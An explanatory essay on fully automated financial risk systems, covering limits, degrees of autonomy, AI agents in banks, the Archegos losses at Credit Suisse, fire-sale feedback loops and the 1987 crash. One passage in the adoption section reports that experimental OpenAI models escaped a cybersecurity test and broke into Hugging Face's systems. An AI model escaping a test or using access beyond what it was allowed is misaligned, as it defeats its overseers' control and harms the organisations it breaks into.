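# Fully Automated Risk Systems That Act Without Humans: The Risks They Would Create

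## What a fully automated risk system is, and how far firms have gone

An automated risk system is software that measures how much a firm could lose and acts on the result. It is fully automated when no person approves the action first. Banks, investment funds, brokers and exchanges all use software to measure risk, but at most banks staff still decide how to respond. A risk manager reads a number and talks to a trader, and somebody decides whether to sell. A fully automated system would make that decision itself. In its most complete form, it would block trades, sell holdings and change how much risk the firm is willing to take. Parts of such a system already operate, mostly under simple fixed rules, but no bank appears to have artificial intelligence running the whole system.

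### Exposure, limits and risk appetite

An exposure is the amount a firm stands to lose if a price moves or if a borrower or trading partner fails. A bank that has lent $50 million to an airline is exposed to that airline, and a fund that owns shares is exposed to their price. Unwinding an exposure means reducing or closing it. A firm can do this by selling the holding, buying back something it sold earlier, withdrawing credit, or hedging, which means taking a second position that gains when the first one loses.

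A firm must take risks to do business, so its board of directors decides how much risk to accept and of what kind. That decision is the firm's risk appetite. A board might express it as the largest loss it would tolerate in a severe recession, but that figure is of little help to a trader making daily decisions. Risk staff therefore translate it into limits for daily use, such as the most the firm may lend to one company or the most one trading desk may lose in a day.

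Banks divide responsibility for risk among three groups, an arrangement bankers call the three lines of defence. Traders and lenders take the risk and are responsible for it. A separate risk department measures their exposures against the limits and challenges them when they go over. Internal auditors check later that both groups followed the rules. The risk department is separate because a person who profits from a position is badly placed to judge when to give it up. A single program that measured exposures, traded on the measurements and moved the limits would remove that separation.

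### One limit breach, from alert to trade

Suppose that a desk at a bank holds $1 billion of corporate bonds. The bank caps the desk's value at risk, a standard estimate of the loss that the desk should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred, at $10 million. If daily price changes follow a bell curve, the estimate is

value at risk = 2.33 × daily volatility × size of the holding

where daily volatility is the standard deviation of the daily price changes. With volatility at 0.4%, the figure comes to $9.3 million and the desk is inside its limit. Then bad news unsettles the market, volatility rises to 0.5%, and the figure becomes $11.65 million. The desk has broken its limit without making a single trade.

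Banks differ in what they do next, but the steps usually run roughly in this order. Software alerts the head of the desk and the desk's risk manager. The risk manager first checks whether the number is right, since an out-of-date price or a missing hedge can produce a false breach. If the breach is real, the desk proposes to sell, to hedge, or to raise the limit temporarily because it expects the market to calm down or because buyers are scarce this week. If it chose to sell, it would have to sell about $142 million of bonds, since at the new volatility a $10 million limit allows a holding of about $858 million. Someone with the authority to decide accepts or refuses the proposal, and that person tends to be more senior when the overrun is larger. A trader then carries out any sale, often in small lots over hours or days, because one large order would push the price down. The next calculation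 shows whether the desk is back under its limit.

Nearly every step there depends on somebody's judgement, and that judgement is inconsistent. *Agentic AI and the Future of Risk Decision-Making* (Citi Institute, 2026), to which Citigroup's risk staff contributed, describes approvals made under time pressure and a central risk appetite that desks and regions interpret differently. The reasons for an approval are gradually lost as teams rotate, so after a loss it is hard to tell a poor decision from bad luck. Citi's staff regard some of the variation as legitimate because conditions differ between markets.

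### Three powers

Software that replaced the people in this chain would need up to three separate powers.

A system with the power to intervene can block or pause activity, for example by refusing a desk's next purchase, freezing a client's account or holding back a payment. Existing exposures remain in place, and a person can usually lift the block an hour later. The pause can still do harm in the meantime, because the desk cannot hedge while it is blocked from trading.

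Unwinding is a more serious power. Selling $142 million of bonds turns a paper loss into a real one and may lower the price for everyone else who holds them. To reverse the sale, the bank would have to buy the bonds back at whatever they cost by then.

A system with the power to change risk appetite can cause or prevent sales by resetting limits, even if it has no permission to trade. If it raises the desk's limit to $12 million, the desk is no longer in breach and doesn't have to sell any bonds. If it lowers the limit to $8 million, the desk must sell about $313 million of bonds instead of $142 million. Moving unused room between desks is routine as long as the total stays as the board fixed it, but a system that changes the total overrides the board.

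Intervention authority is permission for a system to act on the firm's positions or clients without prior human approval. A firm can grant it for blocking orders but not for selling.

### Degrees of independence

How much a system may do is separate from how far it may go before a person gets involved. The bond desk can illustrate five degrees of this independence.

| Degree | What the software does about the breach | What remains for people |
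|---|---|---|
| Alert | Reports that value at risk stands at $11.65 million | Everything after the alert |
| Recommend | Proposes a $142 million sale and drafts the orders | To approve, change or reject the proposal |
| Act unless vetoed | Announces the sale and begins it after a set delay | To object in time |
| Act and report | Sells, then sends a record of what it sold | To review the sale afterwards |
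| Act and alter its own limits | Sells, or moves the limit, whichever suits its goal | To review decisions against a limit that may have moved |

A system that acts and then reports is fully automated. One that acts unless vetoed is a borderline case, since nobody has to approve the sale but somebody can still refuse it. The veto is a real check if a risk manager is at the screen during office hours and has ten minutes to respond, but it is hardly a check if the delay is ten seconds at night. Only the bottom row combines independence with the power over risk appetite.

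### Fixed rules and AI agents

A rule-based system follows fixed conditions and actions that someone wrote in advance. For example, a drawdown rule cuts holdings once losses from the last peak reach a set size. It might sell half of everything after a 10% fall. Anyone can read the rule and work out what it will do at 9% and at 10%, but not how the market will respond.

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a large language model (the kind of model behind chatbots), that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal. An agent told to keep the bond desk inside its limit as cheaply as possible might read the news, fetch prices, compare a sale with a hedge and place orders, in a sequence that nobody set beforehand. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Aldridge, An and colleagues, 2026), a survey, makes a similar distinction, leaving out trading programs that execute fixed strategies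 and rule-based compliance systems that cannot adapt.

The difference shows up in how each kind of system comes to sell. Aldridge and colleagues note that developers often give agents their autonomy through reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. The agent searches for the policy, meaning a mapping from market conditions to actions, that makes this quantity as large as possible:

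E[ Σ γᵗ Rₜ ], with Rₜ = rₜ / σₜ

Here rₜ is the return at time t, σₜ is the volatility, γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less, and E is the expected value. Dividing by σₜ makes the reward for the same return smaller in a turbulent market, and according to Aldridge and colleagues this makes exposure fall as volatility rises. A drawdown rule also reduces exposure, but a person wrote that rule and another person can inspect it. Because the trained agent's selling is a by-product of the reward rather than a written rule, a reviewer has to test the agent to find out when it sells and how much.

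A rule also stays the same until someone edits it. But the Financial Stability Board, the international body that coordinates the work of national financial authorities, warned in October 2026 that agents' actions and capabilities can change over time, especially when they gain new tools or receive new prompts, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026).

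Much of what banks call AI belongs to neither group. For example, a machine-learning model that scores loan applicants learns from data but only produces a prediction, which a fixed rule or an employee then acts on.

### What firms run today

The most independent systems are among the simplest. One example is the liquidation engine, software at an exchange or broker that closes a client's positions when the client's collateral (the cash or assets pledged against losses) runs short. It follows fixed rules, has no discretion about when to act, and reports after it has closed the positions. Liquidation engines closed crypto traders' positions in this way on 10 October 2025.

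Inside banks, more sophisticated software has less authority. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report published in June, describes a regional bank that uses machine learning to spot early signs of trouble in its small-business loans. In 2022 the models identified over 95% of the bank's non-performing small-business loans at least three months before the borrowers had difficulty with repayments. Staff then approached the borrowers about restructuring repayments or adjusting their credit, and more than 80% of the borrowers at risk avoided default. The Board does not give a false-alarm rate or compare these borrowers with similar ones the bank left alone, so it is unclear how many would have recovered anyway. The missing information does little harm while an alert only prompts staff to talk to a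 borrower, but it would matter a great deal if the software withdrew the credit itself.

Several banks use models to approve or decline applications for credit cards, car loans and higher credit lines. These are decisions about exposure, but each is small and concerns a single customer. The Board found more cautious adoption for core financial decisions in the parts of a bank that deal with clients and markets.

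The clearest example of an agent close to having the power to intervene is a fraud-control agent described in the same consultation report. A large international bank was already monitoring more than 80 million signals a day from transactions, card and online payments and its digital channels. In three months, its own engineers built an agent that looks for new fraud patterns in real time, assesses how serious they are and drafts detection rules to intercept them. The bank's fraud analysts must review and approve each new rule before it takes effect. The agent has helped write or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules. The Board credits it with helping to lower fraud losses, which were more than 20% lower in the first half of the bank's 2026 financial year than a year earlier. The Board does not estimate how much of that fall was due to the agent.

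This agent only makes recommendations, but a live rule presumably flags or stops payments without anyone approving each match. People control the rule and software applies it, much as a risk department controls a limit. A bank can correct a wrongly blocked card payment fairly easily, but not a portfolio sold by mistake, so this case is weak evidence about unwinding portfolios.

The Financial Stability Board found "little evidence at present" that firms use generative AI for fully autonomous trading. Firms are exploring agents that scan the news, generate signals and prepare trade instructions. The Citi Institute describes an AI layer that collects past risk approvals and shows staff where a new decision departs from past practice. In that design, AI "does not change risk appetite or replace human decision-makers".

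Adoption surveys can make firms look further along. In a Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey, reported in CNA's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*, 52% of respondents from the financial sector reported active adoption of agentic AI, but more than half of those (29 of the 52 percentage points) were running pilots. "Adoption" is also a vague term, and Alexander and Xiao (2026) warn in *An agentic bank?* that such claims deserve some scepticism without a clear definition.

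US banks have recently begun restricting their AI agents. All the major US banks use them, in businesses including payments and wealth management, according to Hindustan Times' *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents*. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. Unnamed sources told reporters that some banks have since separated their agents from critical systems and limited how long the agents can run and how much work they can do. Derek Waldron, JPMorgan's chief analytics officer, has said that longer-running agents are not ready for corporate use because of security concerns, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*.

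A limited search of the news in late 2026 found no firm that has given an AI agent authority to unwind its positions. Such a firm may still exist, because firms have little reason to publish how their trading controls work.

Practitioners disagree about how long people will keep making risk decisions. Thomas Ribarits, chief risk officer of the European Investment Fund, an EU body that supports finance for small businesses, thinks "we're completely underestimating" the autonomy AI will soon get. He expects systems to make decisions by themselves at speed, "maybe first for simple decisions", according to Energy Risk's *AI autonomy may redefine risk management roles*. Blocking a payment is a simpler decision than selling a bond portfolio. The traders in St. Clair (2026), *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, believe that the risk of rogue agents and the value of human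 relationships will protect their jobs for a while, though they have a stake in the answer. A third view, in Lipsky (2026), *Agentic risk management could arrive ‘sooner than we think’*, is that the models are already capable but banks lack the platforms and governance to run them safely. If so, banks could become less cautious once they have these, even without further advances in AI.

Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, expects something in between for the near term and calls it "bounded autonomy". Agents would serve as supervised assistants, monitors and tightly constrained execution modules, while people made the decisions around them. Gong argues from a conceptual framework and has not counted deployments, but the description fits what banks report. Aldridge and colleagues sketch a more ambitious trading agent that would adapt its own strategy and maintain its own risk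 controls, but human managers would still specify its objectives. Both designs leave room for automatic selling. An agent that sold $142 million of bonds whenever the desk exceeded a limit set by people could still count as a constrained execution module.

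## The argument for taking humans out

The argument for letting a risk system act alone starts with firms that see trouble coming but do nothing until it is expensive. The argument uses six premises to get from there to software that sells without human approval.

1. Losses often grow faster than people decide, and people delay for bad reasons.
2. Cutting an exposure at once saves the firm more than the selling costs it.
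3. This stays true when other firms do the same.
4. The system reads the world correctly and protects the right quantity.
5. The limits it enforces are sound, even when it changes them itself.
6. Its errors can be stopped or repaired.

Therefore the firm is safer without a human in the way.

The bond desk example shows how much the argument assumes. Suppose that selling $142 million of bonds costs half a percent of their value, or $710,000, in fees and worse prices. The bank gains only if the bonds would otherwise have lost more than that, and other holders may be selling the same bonds that morning. The breach also has to be real and the limit worth enforcing. If the sale is a mistake, someone must be able to halt it or buy the bonds back at a bearable price. The full conclusion depends on all six premises, though a narrower one, such as letting software block trades but not sell, might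 hold even if some of them are false.

### Archegos and Credit Suisse

The best-documented case of people failing to act on a limit is Archegos Capital Management, Bill Hwang's private investment firm. When it collapsed in March 2021, its banks lost about $10 billion, and Hetzner (2021) put Credit Suisse's share at just over half. Credit Suisse's board appointed a special committee, whose investigators held more than 80 interviews with current and former staff. The committee published its findings that July in Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021).

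Archegos bet on shares mainly through swaps. In these swaps, the bank pays the client any rise in a share's price and the client pays the bank any fall. The bank usually buys the shares itself as a hedge, so it is safe as long as the client pays. If the client can't pay, the bank is left holding shares that have just fallen in price, and its protection is the initial margin, a deposit the client makes at the start. In 2019 Credit Suisse agreed to cut this deposit from an average of 20% of a swap's value to 7.5%. The deposit also stayed the same in dollars when prices rose. If the shares in a $100 million swap doubled in price, Archegos's $7.5 million deposit was only 3.75% of the new value.

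Two limits were meant to contain the bank's risk from Archegos. The first was $20 million for potential exposure, an estimate (at 95% confidence) of the most the bank could lose if Archegos defaulted. The second was $250 million for the loss, after deducting margin, in a hypothetical crash in which shares fell by 30% in developed markets and 45% in emerging ones. Potential exposure was ten times its limit by April 2020 and reached $528 million in August. The loss in the crash scenario reached $828 million on 22 July 2020 and was over its limit almost every week until Archegos defaulted eight months later.

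Many people at the bank knew about the problems with Archegos. The credit analyst who covered the client pressed the business about the breaches for months. In September 2020 he told his supervisor that the colleagues he trusted to push back had left and that a salesperson was running the risk team inside the business. Senior managers, including the global head of equities, received weekly reports on the client. An oversight committee of senior executives, which the bank had created after losing $214 million on another fund that year, also discussed Archegos that September. It asked to be told of any changes but set no deadline, and it did not discuss Archegos again until 8 March 2021. The investment bank's chief executive and the group's chief risk officer both recalled first hearing about Archegos on the evening of 24 March, when the client said it could not pay.

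Most of the reasons for inaction were poor. Credit Suisse earned about $16 million from Archegos in 2020 and expected about $40 million in 2021. It had the right to demand more margin on three days' notice, but the business treated that right as a "nuclear" option that could end the relationship. Neither of the two heads of the division that served hedge funds believed he was responsible for the US swaps business. Staff also distrusted the potential exposure figures because a new model had produced some large errors in 2020, so they usually responded to an alarming figure by investigating whether it was correct. That was reasonable up to a point, but the scenario figures showed the same danger. Risk staff agreed to a milder scenario and later raised both limits instead of forcing the exposure down.

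In February 2021 Credit Suisse's engineers calculated that applying the margin rules from Archegos's other account to its swaps would require another $3 billion in margin. The head of the business's risk team had an analyst draft easier terms that would require about $1.3 billion, and Archegos ignored them. Meanwhile Archegos asked for its trading gains back, and the bank paid out $2.4 billion between 11 and 19 March. The bank had no legal right to refuse, but it could have demanded new margin at the same time. Its investigators found no evidence that anyone considered doing so.

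On 23 March Archegos had $606 million more at Credit Suisse than it needed. ViacomCBS, its largest holding, was already falling, and the next day another large holding, Tencent Music, dropped about 20%. On the morning of 25 March Credit Suisse demanded more than $2.8 billion, which Archegos did not have. The bank began selling on 26 March and lost about $5.5 billion, more than 300 times what it had earned from Archegos in 2020.

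This is strong evidence that people delay for bad reasons, but much weaker evidence that they react too slowly. Losses came fast in the last days, but staff more or less kept up, and the bank believed it was among the first of Archegos's brokers to serve notice. A quicker response at that point would have gained little, whereas a decision in almost any week of the previous eight months would have been early enough.

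### Whether an automatic rule would have helped

The special committee declined to speculate about whether a different course would have reduced the loss. The answer depends largely on what the rule would have done and when.

A rule that blocked new trades would have been the easiest to impose, because refusing to add to a position requires neither a sale nor the client's consent. The traders did not check credit limits before trading, and in the two weeks before the default alone, a block would have prevented $1.48 billion of net new bets on rising prices. But it would not have changed the existing swaps, whose margin was steadily eroding as prices rose. Archegos's portfolio at the bank grew from $9.5 billion in September 2020 to about $21 billion in March 2021 through both new trades and price rises.

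A rule that required more margin as the portfolio grew could have done more. If Archegos had posted the extra $3 billion in February and everything else had gone the same way, the deposit would have covered more than half the loss. Archegos told Credit Suisse that month that it had $6.6 billion in free cash and spare margin, so it might have been able to pay. But a permanent switch to automatic margins needed Archegos's agreement, and Archegos could have moved to another bank instead. That would also have spared Credit Suisse the loss.

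Other banks' experience suggests that automatic margins were not enough to prevent large losses. Archegos said in October 2020 that Credit Suisse was its only broker that neither adjusted swap margins automatically nor margined the whole portfolio together. If that was true, Nomura and Morgan Stanley each used at least one of these methods and still lost about $2.9 billion and $1 billion respectively. But Archegos is an unreliable source, since it probably misled Credit Suisse about the size of its positions.

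A rule that closed the positions would have worked best in the summer of 2020, when the portfolio was less than half its final size. Credit Suisse could end the swaps on any day, and the main drawback would have been an angry client. By March 2021, some of the largest positions equalled three to seven days of normal trading in those shares, and several other banks held the same positions. A Credit Suisse analyst had warned in February that if one of these positions ran into trouble, "all brokers would be looking to exit simultaneously". A bank that moved first could still limit its losses. Goldman Sachs reported immaterial losses, and its chief executive credited "prompt action", according to BDO's *Credit Suisse and the Archegos collapse*. That shows the value of acting early, but people can act early too, and a rule can't let every bank sell first.

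The rule would also have needed a reliable trigger. The potential exposure figures in the Credit Suisse report give an idea of what it would have had to work with:

| Date | Potential exposure | Limit | Exposure as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 April 2020 | $203 million | $20 million | 10 |
| 24 August 2020 | $528 million | $20 million | 26 |
| End of December 2020 | $31 million | $20 million | 1.5 |
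| 27 January 2021 | $721 million | $20 million | 36 |
| 19 February 2021 | $72 million | $50 million | 1.4 |
| 5 March 2021 | $0.2 million | $50 million | Almost zero |
| 12 March 2021 | $227 million | $50 million | 4.5 |

A system tied to this number would have acted almost a year before the default, but it could also have judged Archegos safe three weeks before it. Part of the fall in February came from $500 million of extra margin that Archegos had agreed to post, but the model never came close to predicting the eventual loss. The scenario measure was steadier, though Archegos could improve it by betting against whole stock indexes. Those bets offset its holdings in a crash that hit every share equally, but gave little protection when only a handful of companies fell.

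False alarms would also have been a problem. In October 2020 the bank's internal auditors counted 1,004 open breaches of credit limits in its trading business. Breaches caused by new trading or collateral changes had been open for 47 days on average, and those caused by market moves for 100 days. The auditors blamed slow decisions but also found that the bank's data controls did not produce accurate exposure figures. Software that cut each of those exposures on the first day would have ended the delays but also sold some positions because of bad data.

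Credit Suisse once had an automatic rule that applied to Archegos. In 2017 the client's main share account became so lopsided that the rule required an extra 10% of margin. Archegos asked to be excused, and the bank removed the rule for that client. An automatic rule would therefore have helped only if the staff who kept giving way could not waive it. This is the best argument in this case for taking humans out, but it supports a simple rule without exceptions, not particularly an AI agent. An agent told to balance the client's revenue against the risk might well have been as lenient as the staff were.

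The bank's remedies removed some discretion but left the larger decisions to people. The special committee recommended "non-discretionary" terms for escalating breaches, and the bank was introducing a procedure to send any large breach still open after five days to its executive board. The bank had moved only four clients to automatic margins before the default, and it moved 195 more within 90 days after it.

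### What practitioners hope to gain from agents

Risk professionals who favour agents usually make a more modest case than the six premises. One example is *The Rise of the Risk Steward* (deRitis, 2026), an article for the Global Association of Risk Professionals (GARP). Cristian deRitis is an economist at Moody's Analytics, which sells risk models and data, and his argument is mainly about cost. Banks could always have monitored their whole loan book continuously, but they would not pay for the computing power and analysts' time it required, especially since nobody could prove that a loss had been avoided. They settled for annual stress tests, periodic reviews and audits of samples.

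An agent would make constant monitoring cheaper. It could watch a portfolio for deterioration, look into anything odd, rerun scenarios when conditions changed, draft remedies and refer anything that needed human judgement to staff. deRitis expects agents to maintain a library of scenarios, so that risk staff can ask each week which ones have become worse for the bank. Agents could also detect when a risk model's data or accuracy was deteriorating, before its output was used in a decision.

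Some of this would have been useful at Credit Suisse. Its risk committees worked from figures that were four to six weeks old, and its credit risk department had to ask the business to run any new scenario on a client's portfolio. Both risk teams were short of experienced staff. But the investigators concluded that the staff already had enough information to see the danger, so better monitoring would have changed little unless someone had acted on it. The bank also did not fund a system change that would have cost only about $150,000 and could have stopped the swap margins from eroding, if Archegos had agreed to it.

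The other attraction is consistency. Citigroup notes that teams within a firm may judge similar risks differently. Credit Suisse waived a margin rule for Archegos, assessed its risk under a milder scenario and gave it grace periods of up to five months. Software that applied the same standard to every client would at least have made those favours easier to notice, but it would also apply any mistake in that standard to every client.

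deRitis does not conclude that agents should take over the decisions. He would start with monitoring and early warning, where a mistaken agent does the least harm, "with humans holding full decision authority", and widen the agents' autonomy as they built up a track record. He also worries that similar agents at different firms would miss the same risks. He describes early changes at many institutions but gives no figures for losses avoided or money saved, so his case is a reasonable expectation about monitoring and says little about whether software should sell.

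Moving from monitoring to selling is a large step. An executive at Aravo, a company that helps firms manage risks from their suppliers, told GARP (2026) that people can ignore a flawed recommendation but may not catch a flawed action until it is under way. The case for full independence therefore rests on the other five premises. It remains to be tested whether immediate selling saves a firm more than it costs, and whether that holds when other firms sell too. The system must also read its data correctly and protect the right thing, and its limits must stay sound if it can change them. People must be able to stop it or repair the damage when it is wrong.

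## How automatic selling feeds back into the losses it responds to

According to premise 2, cutting an exposure at once saves the firm more than the selling costs. In the bond desk example, selling cost a fixed half a percent of the amount sold. But a large sale also lowers the value of everything the firm still holds, which can make the firm breach the limit again.

### From one sale to the next

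A trade's price impact is the change in price that the trade itself causes. A firm selling a large holding quickly has to accept lower prices to find enough buyers. Firms value what they still own at the latest price, so the firm's own selling causes a new loss on what it has left.

Suppose a firm owns bonds worth 100 and borrowed 90 to buy them. Its equity, what would be left after it repaid its debts, is 10. The firm may hold at most ten times its equity, and each unit of value it sells lowers the bonds' price by 0.05%. Bad news then lowers the price by 1%. The bonds are now worth 99 and equity is 9, so the firm may hold only 90 and sells 9. That sale lowers the price by another 0.45% and puts the firm over its limit again.

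| Round | Fall in price | Holding before the sale | Equity | Most it may hold | Amount sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the news) | 1.00% | 99.0 | 9.0 | 90.0 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 0.45% | 89.6 | 8.6 | 86.0 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 0.18% | 85.8 | 8.4 | 84.4 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 0.07% | 84.3 | 8.4 | 83.8 | 0.5 |
| All later rounds | 0.04% | | 8.3 | 83.4 | 0.3 |

The price falls by about 1.75% in total, although the news accounts for only 1%. The firm ends up with equity of about 8.34, compared with 9 if it had ignored its limit and sold nothing. For simplicity, the example assumes that the firm sells each lot at the price before that lot moves the market.

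Selling still gave the firm some protection, because it now loses less if the price keeps falling. But if the drop caused by the firm's own sales is permanent, the price would have to fall roughly another 4% before selling left the firm better off than waiting. If buyers return and the price recovers, selling costs much less, since most of the extra loss was on bonds the firm still owns. Whether Premise 2 holds therefore depends on what the price does next and how much of the fall the firm caused.

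### How large the loop can get

The loop gain is the further price fall caused by the selling that follows a fall, as a share of the fall that set it off. In the example, a fall of 1% leads to a further fall of 0.45%, so the gain is 0.45. If the gain k stays the same in every round, the falls add up to

total fall = initial fall × (1 + k + k² + …) = initial fall / (1 − k)

A gain of 0.5 doubles the initial fall, and a gain of 0.8 multiplies it by five. At a gain of 1 or more, each round is at least as large as the one before, and the selling continues until someone else buys or the firm has nothing left to sell. For the firm above, the formula gives a total fall of 1.82%. The true figure is slightly lower because the gain decreases a little each round as the firm's holding shrinks.

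The first-round gain for a firm with a borrowing limit is

k = (maximum leverage − 1) × size of holding × price impact per unit

where leverage is assets divided by equity. Here that is 9 × 100 × 0.0005 = 0.45. A firm with a holding a tenth as large would have a gain of 0.045 and would barely notice its own impact. If the original firm could borrow up to twenty times its equity and had done so, its gain would be 0.95, and the formula would turn a 1% fall into a 20% one. So premise 2 is fairly safe for a small holder in a busy market. It is much less safe for a bank like Credit Suisse, whose largest Archegos positions equalled several days of normal trading.

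The formula assumes that impact is proportional to sales. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) derives it under that assumption but uses a square-root law to simulate AI-advised portfolios. Under such a law, selling four times as much only doubles the impact. If the first sale in the example still lowered the price by 0.45%, the second would lower it by about 0.08% instead of 0.18%, for a total fall of about 1.55%. Each round then has a smaller gain than the last, so cascades tend to limit themselves. But in Kohli's model, a given sale also has more impact when volatility is higher, so the loop is stronger in an already turbulent market.

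### Limits that tighten when prices move

As the bond desk showed, a value-at-risk limit can force a sale when prices become more volatile, even if the desk has plenty of equity. Risk software often updates its volatility estimate every day by giving a fixed weight to the latest price change. With the 6% weight that Kohli uses, the calculation is

new variance = 0.94 × old variance + 0.06 × (latest price change)²

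where variance is the square of volatility. Suppose that the desk has sold its $142 million of bonds and is back at its limit, holding $858 million with volatility at 0.5%. If the price drops 1% that day, partly because of the sale, the volatility estimate rises to about 0.54%. The limit now allows a holding of only $790 million, while the desk owns about $850 million, so it has to sell another $60 million. A 1% price rise would raise the estimate just as much, because the formula squares the change.

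In *Endogenous and Systemic Risk*, Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2013) call the extra volatility that such reactions create endogenous risk, because it arises inside the market rather than from the news. In their model, financial firms maximise profit and are indifferent to risk, but their value at risk must not exceed their capital. Other investors buy more when prices are low. The limit on value at risk makes the firms behave as if they disliked risk, especially when they have little capital.

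The rule's effect on the market depends on that capital. When firms have plenty, they absorb shocks, and prices move less than they would on the news alone. When capital is scarce, a price fall uses up some of what remains and tightens the limit, so the firms sell into the fall and volatility climbs well above its normal level. Danielsson and colleagues also simulated prices with and without these firms, using the same sequence of shocks, and found that prices rose higher and then crashed further with the firms present. Measured risk is low in quiet periods, so the rule allows firms to build up large positions, which leaves them with more to sell when prices fall.

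Danielsson and colleagues roughly matched the model to the daily returns of risky shares but did not estimate it from data. The model is therefore better evidence that the loop can arise than of how large it usually is. Still, it reveals a problem for premise 2, because a limit is most likely to force sales when selling does the most damage. Some of that damage falls on other holders of the same assets. In the VoxEU column *Modelling financial turmoil through endogenous risk*, the three economists warn that steps one institution takes to become sounder may make others less sound.

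Strict enforcement can also make a firm's spare capital useless. Danielsson and colleagues retell a story by the economist Charles Goodhart, in which a traveller arrives at a station late at night and finds one taxi. The driver refuses to take him because local rules require a taxi to be at the stand at all times. Similarly, if software sells the moment a firm goes below its capital buffer, the firm can't use that buffer to get through a bad week.

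### When lenders tighten their terms

Lenders can make the loop stronger. *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2009) describes two spirals that reinforce each other. In the loss spiral, falling prices reduce traders' capital and they have to sell, as in the example above. In the margin spiral, lenders respond to turbulent prices by requiring traders to fund a larger share of each position themselves. Suppose the firm's lenders had raised that share from 10% to 15% after the first 1% fall. Its equity of 9 would then have supported a holding of only 60, and it would have had to sell 39 instead of 9. Real margins can rise even more sharply, as in October 1987, when the margin on a contract tied to the S&P 500 share index rose from $5,000 to $15,000.

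When prices fall, the margin lenders ask for depends partly on whether they know why. If they know that a price is low only because sellers have arrived before buyers, they can safely ask for less margin, since the price is likely to recover. But if they can't tell a temporary shortage of buyers from bad news, they may ask for more. That forces traders to sell, which worsens the shortage and adds to the losses the lenders feared. An automated risk system that uses only price data can't tell the difference either, so it may sell in response to a shortage of buyers that its own orders created.

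### Selling before buyers arrive

Buyers take time to appear because some need to raise cash or get approval and others aren't watching. In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model, investors whose buying and selling would cancel out reach the market at different times, so the price moves unless traders with spare capital take the other side of the early trades.

The speed of selling therefore matters as well as the amount. Suppose half of the remaining price pressure from a sale fades every hour as buyers come in. According to a formula in Kohli, the largest price drop from selling in five equal hourly lots would be 39% of the drop from selling everything at once. If the impact is instead permanent and proportional to sales, spreading them out doesn't reduce the total fall.

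With people in charge, each round in the table might take hours. Fully automated software could run through every round in seconds. Each fall in price would trigger more selling, and the software would finish selling before most buyers had noticed the lower price.

People can also decide to leave a risk limit breached for a while. When a price has fallen mainly because buyers are scarce, an experienced risk manager may save the firm money by giving the desk a few days to get back under the limit, while a system without that option sells at whatever price it can get. People at Credit Suisse abused this freedom for eight months, though.

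Programmers could make software wait too, by having it sell in small lots or pause when trading is thin, and buyers can also use fast software. But someone has to decide in advance how long the system may wait. That limit could be so long that the system repeats Credit Suisse's mistake, or so short that it sells when there are almost no buyers.

### Portfolio insurance and the crash of 1987

The stock market crash of October 1987 is the best-known case in which formulas called for large-scale selling. Pension funds and other large investors were using a technique called portfolio insurance to protect themselves against falling share prices. Instead of buying put options, which give the right to sell at a fixed price, advisers used formulas to imitate them by selling as the market fell and buying as it rose. In stories.finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, a staff member who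 investigated the crash calls this a "sell low and buy high strategy". The losses from trading this way were supposed to be smaller than the price of the options.

The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which investigated the crash for the White House, put the assets under portfolio insurance at $60 billion to $90 billion. After a 10% fall in the market, a typical formula required selling more than 20% of the portfolio. Most insurers sold index futures, contracts whose value follows a whole share index, because these were quicker and cheaper to trade than shares. Other traders then bought the cheap futures and sold the shares, which spread the selling to the stock market. The Task Force thought portfolio insurance had also helped push up prices earlier that year, because pension funds bought more shares believing they could sell quickly.

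Prices started to fall on Wednesday 14 October, after news of an unexpectedly large US trade deficit and a proposal in Congress to remove tax benefits for takeovers. By Friday's close the market had fallen about 10%. The formulas called for at least $12 billion of sales by then, but the insurers had sold less than $4 billion. Other traders could see that more selling was coming, so some sold first, hoping to buy back at lower prices. One client had followed its adviser's instructions exactly since Wednesday, and over the weekend the adviser told it to sell 70% of its remaining shares.

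On Monday the Dow Jones Industrial Average, a US share index, fell 22.6%. Portfolio insurers sold futures equivalent to about $4 billion of shares, more than 40% of the day's futures trading, excluding trades by the exchange's own floor traders. Three insurers also sold almost $2 billion of shares. One institution sold shares in 13 batches of nearly $100 million each and stopped at about 2 p.m. Delays in the New York Stock Exchange's order system also discouraged traders who had been buying futures and selling shares. With less selling, the Dow briefly recovered to 2,000 points. But those traders' withdrawal also left fewer buyers for futures, which dropped far below the price of the underlying shares. That put off people who might have bought shares, and the Dow lost almost 300 more points before the close.

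Even that day's selling by the insurers was only "a small fraction of the sales dictated by the formulas of their models", according to the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms. People decided whether to follow the formulas, and many held back. Fully automated software following the same formulas would have sold at least another $8 billion by Friday. Some insurers might have sold at better prices, and other traders would have had a smaller backlog of pending sales to exploit. But the extra sales would probably have pushed prices down sooner, and each further fall would have triggered more selling.

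Investigators disagreed about how much of the crash the loop explained. In the CFTC's *Final Report on Stock Index Futures and Cash Market Activity* (1988), staff at the US futures regulator rejected the "cascade theory". They found that the insurers' heaviest futures selling on Monday did not coincide with the weakest futures prices. In the first half hour of trading, one mutual fund group sold nearly three times as many shares as the traders who were selling shares against futures. Many firms using portfolio insurance sold less than their plans implied or dropped the plans. Prices also failed to recover after the mechanical selling died down, and a week later the Dow was only 55 points above Monday's close. The staff concluded that investors had changed their minds about what shares were worth.

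The stronger objection is that prices did not recover. If formula-driven selling had merely pushed prices below what investors thought shares were worth, bargain hunters should have pushed them back up. But shares were very expensive by historical standards before the crash, so the loop may have triggered a fall that was due anyway. The mismatch in timing matters less, because traders who sold to get ahead of the insurers would have sold at different times.

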